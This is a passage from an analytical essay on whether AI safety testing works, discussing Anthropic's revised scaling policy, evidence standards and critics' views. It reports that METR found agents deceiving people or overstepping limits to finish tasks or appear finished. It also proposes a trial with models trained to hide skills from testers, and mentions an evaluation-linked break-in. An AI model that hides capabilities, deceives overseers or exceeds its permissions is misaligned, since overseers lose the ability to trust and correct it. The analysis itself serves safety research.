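| Which alternatives could pass | A national legislature first lets a test result stop a release, or first limits AI development directly | A test-based halt: Habryka and Hubinger. A direct limit: Karnofsky | Inferred |
| Which alternatives could pass | Voluntary policies make binding regulation harder to pass | Christiano | Stated |

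The trial with hidden skills is probably the most useful one that could be run now. It would measure how often testers miss a danger, which is the information that tests for deception most lack. Barnett and Thiergart could object that a model trained to hide one skill may be easier to catch than a model that has learned to deceive on its own. They would be right, so if testers found the hidden skills, that should only partly persuade them. If testers missed the skills, the result would be harder to dismiss, because testers who miss the easier case can hardly claim to catch the harder one.

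The table lists no test for Alfour because no test result would meet his standard of proof. Evidence could still change his view of whether evaluators help or hinder a ban, so discussing that with him is more promising than discussing the quality of the tests.

All of these tests work better if people write down their forecasts beforehand. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a roundup of reactions, was willing to give him credit but looked for an earlier statement in which he called the policy empty and found none. Habryka had told Anthropic's staff that the company would drop its security requirement before having to meet it. Habryka's record should count for more on this question,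 even with people who find Yudkowsky's general outlook more convincing.

### Findings that both sides would claim

An event is evidence for one view over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first view. Suppose someone is evenly split between "testing works well enough" and "it doesn't", and thinks a certain event had a 60% chance under the first view and 50% under the second. If it happens, their confidence that testing works well enough should rise from 50% to about 55%. If the event was equally likely under both views, their confidence shouldn't change, however dramatic the event was.

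The Hugging Face break-in comes close to such evidence. Defenders can argue that it shows why companies need more testing and more outside monitoring, while critics can argue that a test of dangerous abilities itself became dangerous. Some accident of this kind was fairly likely under either view, so the break-in alone is weak evidence for either. It is more informative that the evaluation alerted no one before the victim was harmed, which somewhat favours the critics.

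METR found that agents inside companies, when faced with hard tasks, routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A concerned reader will remember the deception, while a sceptic who doubts that AI seeks power will remember what METR didn't find. To test which view the evidence supports, one would have to ask both readers beforehand how often they expected to see deception without any attempt to gain power.

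A clean test result gives neither side a reason to change its mind, because people who think the fears are overblown and people who think models can hide their abilities both expect one. It becomes informative only once researchers know how often the test misses a dangerous model.

Part of the dispute over Anthropic's rewritten policy isn't about evidence. The same roundup, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the commentator 1a3orn, who noticed that opponents of the change tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while supporters talked about the greater good. Habryka replied that both were right, since the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. Someone who thinks Anthropic wronged the people who relied on its promise won't change their mind on learning that the new policy reduces risk. They may accept that it does and still, without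 contradiction, trust the company's next promise less.
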